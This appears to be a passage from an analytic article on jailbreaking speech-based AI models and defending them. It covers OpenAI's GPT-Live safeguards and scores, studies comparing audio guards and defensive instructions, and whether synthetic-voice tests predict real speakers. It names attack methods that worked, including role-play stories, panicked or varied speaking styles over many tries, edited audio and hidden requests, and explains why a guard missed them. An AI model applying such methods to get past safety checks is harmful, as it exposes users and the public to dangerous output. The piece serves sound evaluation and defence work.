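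A turn-based model can generate speech faster than the speech plays, which gives a classifier time to check it before the listener hears it. A full-duplex model cannot generate speech far in advance because its next sound depends on what the user is doing at that moment.

Stopping an answer after five words would make lock-picking instructions useless, but it would be too late to stop a slur. Instructions can also be harder to recognise early, since an answer about locks may begin with several innocent sentences about pins and springs. A check that reacts to the first suspicious phrase will interrupt many innocent conversations, while one that waits for certainty will let more harmful speech through.

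Checking a conversation repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, a system that checks every second and wrongly flags harmless speech once in 1,000 checks would interrupt about 45% of innocent ten-minute conversations ($1-0.999^{600}$). The true figure would be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same audio and tend to make the same decision. Still, a streaming check needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check than a filter that examines each message once.

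### What OpenAI runs on GPT-Live

If a ChatGPT user tells GPT-Live a story designed to get a dangerous answer, the first obstacle is the model's training, which included dedicated work on the main risk areas.

If the model starts to answer anyway, a second layer of protection can intervene. OpenAI's system checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. When it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. The milder options make false alarms less disruptive, because a wrongly steered reply may only sound a little odd, which is much less annoying than having the call ended by mistake. OpenAI hasn't explained how the steering works.

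OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing self-harm support process to voice, including the offer of a crisis helpline. It also trained the model to behave appropriately for a user's age. Parents can turn voice off for a teenager, and those with linked accounts may get a notification if the teenager shows signs of suicidal intent.

If GPT-Live passes the request to a text model, that model may refuse it too. OpenAI judged that without help from a second model, neither version of GPT-Live could plausibly reach the "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That level is defined in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. So a jailbreak that works only on the voice model gives the attacker access only to the less capable model, which also couldn't run code at launch.

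The last layer works over a longer period. OpenAI monitors voice conversations with the same systems it uses for text, and can act against people who break its rules. In biology and chemistry, its automated monitors can also make the service worse for anyone who keeps trying, which is a sensible response to best-of-N attacks. This approach would be harder to use on a business's phone line, where a caller may have no account to restrict.

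Businesses that build on GPT-Live may also have a different second layer. OpenAI lets them hand work to another company's text model, whose answers reflect that company's safety training. GPT-Live-1 provides transcripts of the user's speech and the text of its own replies, so businesses can add text filters. OpenAI's September announcement for developers doesn't mention the streaming checks, which leaves it unclear whether they run on business calls as they do in ChatGPT.

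A business can also limit what the assistant can do. In OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live-1 to its programming agent, Codex, the agent can read files but not change them. Even if someone persuaded the assistant to delete the files, the agent couldn't do it.

### How GPT-Live-1 scored against Advanced Voice Mode

The July system card compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult requests, one from real users and one synthetic. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and 1 is perfect.

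| Category | Real users: Advanced Voice Mode | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
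| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The largest gain on real users' requests was for illicit behaviour, where the failure rate fell from 26% to 3%. This category is the closest to the requests in most jailbreak studies. GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, improved even more there, with its failure rate falling from 40% to 6%.

GPT-Live-1 did worse in only one category, emotional reliance (people becoming too dependent on the assistant), and only with real users, where its score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The mini model slipped from 0.97 to 0.95 on real users' sexual requests. OpenAI reports that neither drop was statistically significant, but a real decline is still possible. If OpenAI used the usual 5% threshold and treated the two models' answers as independent samples, the drop in emotional reliance would become significant at roughly 270 examples, so that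 category probably had no more than a few hundred. The gain on illicit behaviour is large enough to be convincing with a few dozen examples.

However, the way OpenAI chose the requests favours the new model. It built the real-user test around cases where Advanced Voice Mode wasn't yet giving ideal responses, and aimed the synthetic test at areas where it expected existing models to struggle. If two equally safe models each failed on their own random 5% of requests, a test made only from the first model's failures would score the first model 0 and the second about 0.95. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, because Advanced Voice Mode scored as high as 0.96, but it may account for some of the improvement. For the same reason, the scores don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out.

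The real-user recordings came from people who had agreed to share their audio. OpenAI filtered out ineligible recordings and removed personal details, then transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and graded it. It's not entirely clear from this description whether the model received the recording or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the test couldn't show how it responds to tone of voice.

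For the synthetic test, OpenAI generated requests from its safety policies, converted them to speech and played the audio to the model. These requests tend to be clear and deliberate. Real ones are more often ambiguous, come after a longer conversation, or include persistent attempts to steer the model. That may be why GPT-Live-1's gain over Advanced Voice Mode was much larger on the synthetic requests, where the average across eight categories rose from 0.72 to 0.95, than on the real ones, where the average across six rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Advanced Voice Mode's lower score on the synthetic set also left more room for improvement.

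OpenAI ran both tests with delegation on, to match how people use the product. A business that connects a different text model can't assume it will get the same scores.

### Jailbreak tests and the October update

The July card contains no attack success rate for jailbreaks. The closest data comes from the persistent users in the real-user test, but OpenAI didn't score them separately. OpenAI also had red teamers attack the model in several languages, first before any safety training and then in two more rounds. They tested the model without the system-level safeguards, and covered subjects including scams, childlike voices and altered audio. OpenAI concluded that its fixes for the problems they found were robust, but didn't publish how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded.

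Red teaming with the safeguards switched off is a good way to test the model's training, because the checks can't hide its mistakes, but it provides no evidence about the checks themselves. OpenAI hasn't published how quickly they react, how many harmful answers they stop or how often they interrupt innocent conversations. The July card also doesn't report how often the model refuses benign requests, although the 2024 GPT-4o card did. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that GPT-Live-1 earned some of its higher scores by refusing more of everything.

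The October update, GPT-Live-1.1, has its own system card, listed in the index of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site. The July scores are for the earlier model and shouldn't be used as evidence about the update, because further training can strengthen or weaken refusals.

### Two defences on ten open models

The May 2026 comparison by Feng and colleagues provides independent evidence about the drawbacks of defences. They repeated their attacks on ten open models with two defences. One was VoiceShield, an audio guard based on OpenAI's transcription model Whisper. It checks each recording first and returns a fixed refusal if it classifies the recording as harmful. The other was a defensive instruction, a written message telling the model to be careful.

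| Test | No defence (%) | Audio guard (%) | Defensive instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Known type of text jailbreak, read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Story or role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless content | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Different speaking styles and languages, 20 tries | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Edited audio, 20 tries | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
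| Average attack success | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The published averages include the plain requests, which aren't jailbreaks. Without them, the attack success rate is 28.0% with no defence, 19.0% with the guard and 7.7% with the instruction, and the comparison hardly changes.

Feng and colleagues describe the guard as the more precise defence because it refuses fewer harmless requests, but it also stops fewer attacks. By the published averages, the guard lowered attack success by 8.0 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 13.6, or 1.7 points for each point of protection. The instruction lowered attack success by 18.1 points and raised wrongful refusals by 29.0, or 1.6 points for each point of protection. By this measure, the two defences have about the same trade-off, but the instruction gives more protection.

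That trade-off looks worse in practice because most people who call an assistant mean no harm. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, then over 100,000 requests the guard would prevent about eight harmful answers and add almost 13,600 wrongful refusals of harmless requests. Real callers should be wrongly refused much less often, because the harmless requests in the test come from JailbreakBench, whose creators wrote them on the same themes as the harmful ones. A question about the weather is much less likely to set off a guard. A pharmacy or a legal helpline, whose customers often ask about sensitive subjects, could see a refusal rate closer to the test result.

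### Why the guard missed varied speaking styles

The guard almost eliminated known jailbreaks but barely affected the search over speaking styles and languages, which still succeeded on 44.1% of requests. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard doesn't cover the range of speech an attacker can search.

The timing data suggest that the guard also missed most of the harmful plain requests. With the guard on, all ten models rejected 87 of the 200 plain requests (100 harmful and 100 harmless). The guard itself blocked 40 of those 87 (46%). At least 14 of the 40 must have been harmless to account for the rise in wrongful refusals, so the guard blocked at most 26 of the 100 harmful requests.

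VoiceShield seems to recognise the wording of a jailbreak much better than it recognises a harmful request. A recording in an unusual style contains the plain request without any jailbreak wording, so the guard has little to detect. Most of the recordings were also in languages other than English, which may have made detection harder.

Having 20 tries helps the attacker too. Suppose that $k$ of the 20 versions would work on the unprotected model, and the guard blocks each with probability $g$, independently. To prevent a success it has to block all of them, which happens with probability

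$$g^k$$

If $g$ is 0.26, the guard prevents 26% of successes when only one version works, 7% when two work and 2% when three do. The measured drop, from 45.8% to 44.1%, is a relative reduction of about 4%, so a guard with these weaknesses could be expected to make little difference. A guard that blocked 90% of the versions would do much better, but it would still fail on about 27% of requests for which three versions work.

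The defensive instruction worked better against the same search, cutting its success rate to 9.8%, because it affects how the model responds to every version. But much of its effect seems to come from making the models more cautious in general. All ten models answered 23 of the 200 plain requests with no defence, but only two with the instruction. Stories remained a problem, and a single story worked about as often as 20 speaking styles.

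### How much time do the defences take?

The guard took 0.136 seconds per request, which few callers would notice. It saved time on some requests because the model didn't have to answer those the guard blocked. Across the requests that all ten models rejected, the average total time, including the time the researchers' judge took to mark the answer, fell from 2.8 seconds to 2.0. The instruction also saved time by making refusals shorter.

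These timings apply to a turn-based assistant, which has the user's complete request before it answers. A full-duplex model may murmur or reply while the user is still talking, so a guard would have to judge unfinished sentences and would have more chances to be wrong. Feng and colleagues tested no full-duplex models or commercial assistants. The attackers in their experiment also did not adapt to the defences, whereas a real attacker could learn which wordings the guard misses.

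Other defences work inside the model, so they don't have to wait for a separate classifier. Feng and colleagues describe one, SARSteer, that shifts the model's internal state in a direction associated with refusing, roughly the reverse of Foo and Lee's experiment, which removed such a direction. SARSteer could act from the start of a reply, but constantly pushing the model towards refusing might also make it refuse more innocent callers. The May comparison didn't include SARSteer.

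## Do tests with synthetic speech predict what happens with real speakers?

Tests with synthetic speech seem to predict what happens when a person simply reads a harmful request aloud. In the largest direct comparison, 12 models gave harmful answers to people about as often as to a synthetic voice. There is much less evidence about emotional speech, and very little about live calls, in which people hesitate, interrupt and correct themselves. Other features of the tests, such as the absence of a safety filter, can change the results more than using a synthetic voice does.

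### Why researchers use synthetic voices

Researchers use synthetic speech partly because paying people to record large test sets would be slow and expensive. The recordings that Peng and colleagues made for *JALMBench* last more than 1,000 hours. Software also gives researchers control over how the speech sounds. Qian and Li could make one voice say the same sentence calmly, in a panic and at 235 words per minute. Song and colleagues spread their recordings over 118 synthetic voices in four English accents to avoid bias from individual voices. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, relied mainly on one American voice, "Rachel", when they tested single audio edits.

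Synthetic speech also spares people from reading requests about bombs and self-harm aloud. For their human recordings, Peng and colleagues recruited six PhD students, got their consent and submitted the plan for ethical review. They promised not to publish the recordings, which protects the students but prevents other researchers from rerunning that part of the test.

A synthetic voice normally reads only the written text, while a person might ask, "Can I take two, no, sorry, three of these?", with an echo from the bathroom and somebody else talking. *SpokenUS* (2026), a paper on simulating the users of voice assistants, reports that ordinary synthetic speech lacks such stumbles and emotional variation. *SDiaReward* (2026) distinguishes two problems: synthesis loses vocal cues, and written scripts differ from spontaneous speech. Having volunteers read a script restores some of the vocal cues,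 but the wording is still written English.

Speech synthesis software can also add oddities. Some of the automatically generated jailbreaks that Song and colleagues used contained garbled words, which the software spelled out letter by letter.

### Six people reading plain requests

The six students were a man and a woman from each of three groups: Chinese, Indian and white American. Each recorded all 246 plain requests. Peng and colleagues compared the results with those for Google's default American voice and several other synthetic voices. The table shows the attack success rate for seven of the 12 models.

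| Model | Six people, average (%) | Default voice (%) | Female (%) | Male (%) | Australian (%) | British (%) | Indian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit LM | 26.9 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 38.6 |
| SALMONN-13B | 33.5 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 19.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.2 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 57.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 58.9 | 65.0 |
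| VITA-1.5 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 22.1 | 24.5 |

Results for the human and default synthetic voices differed by less than 1.5 percentage points on 10 of the 12 models. This is good evidence that the default voice was a fair substitute for people reading short, plain requests.

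Changing the synthetic voice sometimes had a larger effect. The male and female voices doubled the success rate on Qwen2-Audio, while a British accent halved it on SALMONN-13B. Peng and colleagues conclude that the voice has little effect, which is true on average but not for every model. A study that tests one model with one stock voice could therefore report a success rate several percentage points too high or too low.

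The human column is an average over six people, and Peng and colleagues don't report each person's rate. If five speakers had succeeded 5% of the time and the sixth 18%, the average would still be about 7%. The test also covered only plain requests, so it can't show whether people tell a jailbreak story as effectively as software does.

Changing the language made a bigger difference than changing the voice. When software read translations in nine other languages, the average success rate fell in all of them, to between 6.5% in Russian and 18.9% in Chinese. In most of the tests described earlier, it rose. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to limited training data in those languages, and many of these older models probably didn't understand the requests. Qwen2-Audio's rate, however, rose to 27.2% in Portuguese.

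Other researchers have also recorded people, but mostly to answer different questions. Savoldi and colleagues used real voices to compare five languages, and Yu and colleagues compared human speech with typed text in their small check.

### Three people acting panicked

Qian and Li found that a panicked synthetic voice greatly weakened Qwen2-Audio's refusals. They also ran a pilot in which three people, described as native or accented English speakers, each recorded the same 20 requests. The requests succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings (41.7%) when speakers were coached to sound panicked and in 19 of 60 (31.7%) when they used a commanding tone. In the main test, the synthetic panicked and commanding voices had succeeded 40.0% and 30.5% of the time.

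The match is encouraging, but 60 recordings can't establish it. If they were independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the panic rate would be

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.417 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.417\times 0.583}{60}} \approx 0.417 \pm 0.125$$

or 29% to 54%. The interval for the commanding tone is 20% to 43%, so the pilot can't show that panic works better than commanding.

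The true uncertainty is larger, because the recordings aren't independent. One speaker may have a better microphone or be a more convincing actor, which affects all 20 of that person's recordings. Statisticians often allow for this by estimating how many independent recordings would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of recordings per speaker and $\rho$ measures how alike one speaker's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different speakers) to 1 (identical). With $m = 20$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 60 recordings give about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 20% to 63%.

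Qian and Li don't report a count for each speaker, which would show how much the speakers differed. Suppose the speakers succeeded 5, 8 and 12 times out of 20, which adds up to 25. A 95% interval for the average speaker that treats each speaker as one observation would run from 0% to about 85%. The shared requests cause a similar problem. In the main test, the same requests tended to work in several tones, so three recordings of one request provide less information than recordings of three different requests.

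A bigger weakness is that Qian and Li report no results for the same people speaking calmly, so the pilot can't show that panic raised anyone's success rate. Peng and colleagues' result helps a little, because human speakers making plain requests to Qwen2-Audio succeeded only 7.2% of the time. But the requests and judges differed, and the PJ-Break paper doesn't name the model used in the pilot or explain how Qian and Li chose the 20 requests. If they chose requests that had already worked in a synthetic panicked voice, the human rate would be too high.

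*On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) reports that software trained to recognise emotion in human speech became much less accurate on synthetic speech, and vice versa. So the two kinds of emotional speech differ in ways that affect a model. The human recordings in that study came from collections made with actors, and acted or coached panic isn't real fear. Researchers can't ethically terrify volunteers to find out how a model responds, and nobody knows whether real fear would weaken refusals more or less than an imitation.

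### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

Qian and Li also played their recordings through a smartphone and re-recorded them from one metre away in a quiet room. Models still gave harmful answers, but less often than when they received the original files. This suggests that tests that send files directly overstate what an attacker could achieve with a loudspeaker. It is unclear by how much, because Qian and Li don't have complete, checked counts for this test.

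The playback result also doesn't show how room sound affects jailbreaks in general, because it covers only one room, one distance and no background noise. Roh and colleagues found the opposite when they simulated reverberation, which greatly increased the success of jailbreaks spoken in an American voice. Their simulation garbled the speech, though, so the playback result may be closer to what happens in an ordinary quiet room.

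### Real speech is often harder to understand

The largest matched comparisons of human and synthetic speech measure ability rather than safety. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) estimated how many real recordings a synthetic test set is worth for measuring transcription errors. They made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran both versions through speech recognisers. A synthetic set is worth 50 recordings if its error rate is as close to the true rate as the error rate of a random sample of 50 real recordings would be on average.

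Test sets made with stock voices from three text-to-speech systems were as useful as 2, 9 and 56 recordings of real speakers. Cloning each speaker's voice and copying the sound of the original recording raised the best result to 122 (95% interval 49 to 239). Even the poor sets ranked the speech recognisers fairly well. This study didn't test refusals, but if they behave similarly, synthetic tests could be better at ranking models than at estimating how often each one fails.

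Synthetic speech usually makes models look more capable. *VoxMind* (2026) tested a system that uses software tools on 150 spoken requests, in both human and synthetic voices. The system's two scores were 86.0% and 60.7% with human speech, and 93.3% and 67.3% with synthetic speech. The voices alone don't explain the gap, because the human set deliberately included 60 recordings with stuttering, hesitation or noise.

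*Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 2.1% on synthetic recordings of children's speech and 16.4% on real ones. The recogniser was trained on similar synthetic speech, which exaggerates the difference, but the result is still a reason to be careful with child-safety tests that use synthetic children's voices, such as those in *VoxSafeBench*.

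The pattern has exceptions. For *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) collected unscripted conversations from 47 people, transcribed 385 of the conversations and had software read the transcripts aloud. Models that answered in text did 7.5% better, in relative terms, with the synthetic versions than with the original recordings, while models that answered in speech did 2.5% worse.

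Hesitation and noise in real speech could lower the attack success rate by making a model misunderstand more harmful requests, but they could also raise it by weakening the model's refusals. A model that understands synthetic speech better therefore won't necessarily give more harmful answers to it. Researchers would have to measure both understanding and refusal with real speakers to know whether tests with synthetic speech overestimate or underestimate the attack success rate.

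### Audio files and live products

Most tests send a recording straight to a model, without the further safety checks in a product such as ChatGPT, so attacks look more successful than they would be in the product. Peng and colleagues' tests of defences suggest how large the difference could be. When they ran the classifier Llama Guard 3 on the models' written answers, the success rate for plain spoken requests fell from 21.5% to 0.4%. Averaged over plain requests and eight attacks, it fell only from 53.7% to 35.7%. Llama Guard 3 had the complete written answer, which a check on live speech doesn't have.

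Single-turn tests probably understate what a patient attacker can do. Peng and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN-13B often agreed to help and then stopped. They counted these replies as failed attacks, but a real caller could say "go on".

Live conversation also creates problems for the attacker. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only human recordings, marked for five kinds of disfluency, to test whether voice systems could complete tasks. The best system, GPT-Realtime, succeeded 60% of the time, and speakers correcting themselves was a common cause of failure. In *τ-Voice* (2026), voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise, accents and realistic turn-taking. A harmful request with several steps might fail for the same reasons.

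Longer conversations make it harder to predict whether real speakers would succeed more or less often than synthetic tests suggest. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) found that three systems followed instructions less well as a live conversation went on. This could help an attacker if the model stopped following its safety rules, but not if it failed to follow the attacker's request.

### How far can the automatic judges be trusted?

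Qian and Li had people check 200 of the answers marked by their three automatic judges. They report agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 among the three human annotators and 0.76 between the judges and the human majority, so the judges agreed with the majority about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. If half the answers were harmful, a kappa of 0.76 would mean agreement on about 88% of all answers. The annotators agreed least about misinformation (0.68).

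These figures don't show whether the judges were too strict or too lenient. The judge used by Peng and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.97 on 180 answers, and in all three disagreements it marked an answer unsafe that people considered safe. This suggests that it slightly overcounts unsafe answers.

An error rate this low hardly affects the comparison between four successes and 38. It matters more when a model almost never gives harmful answers, or when the attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail a best-of-20 test on 33% of requests ($1-0.98^{20}$). To limit this problem, Hughes and colleagues excluded answers of 50 words or fewer and those that only restated the request.

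### Papers about old models

Qian and Li presented their paper in November 2026, but most of their evidence concerns Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model. They describe their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash as "historical". In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested newer open models, including Qwen3-Omni, though still with synthetic speech.

Old results probably overstate how easy current models are to jailbreak, since many newer ones refuse more reliably. This may not hold for a particular product, because an update can weaken refusals, as happened with the later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

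### What would a sound test contain?

Such a study would need many more speakers. Estimating a success rate near 40% to within five points, with $\rho$ at 0.1, would take about 1,070 recordings from 54 people if each person made 20. If each made only five, it would take 520 recordings from 104 people. These figures ignore the extra uncertainty from reusing requests. The researchers would publish the results for each speaker, at least as anonymous counts.

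Each person would make the same requests calmly and with emotion, and software would produce matching versions. Some requests would be unscripted. Gosai and colleagues gave their speakers an outline to put in their own words, and the same method would work for a jailbreak story. To spare volunteers the worst material, researchers could record them saying harmless things and, with their consent, use clones of their voices for that material. They would then need to check the clones against a smaller set of real recordings.

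The test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, as *AOR-Bench* (2026) does, to measure how often the model refuses them. It would also check that the model understood each request. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports "comprehension-aware" success and refusal rates for this purpose.

The researchers would play the recordings to the product with its safety checks on, and send the same files directly to the same version of the model. Comparing the results would show how much the checks and the room affect them. The researchers would document the room and microphone, as *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) recommends, and repeat the calm recordings as often as the emotional ones. In some calls, a person would speak live and could respond to a refusal. Human judges who didn't know which voice had made the request would grade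 a sample of the answers. The researchers would rerun the test when the company updated the model.
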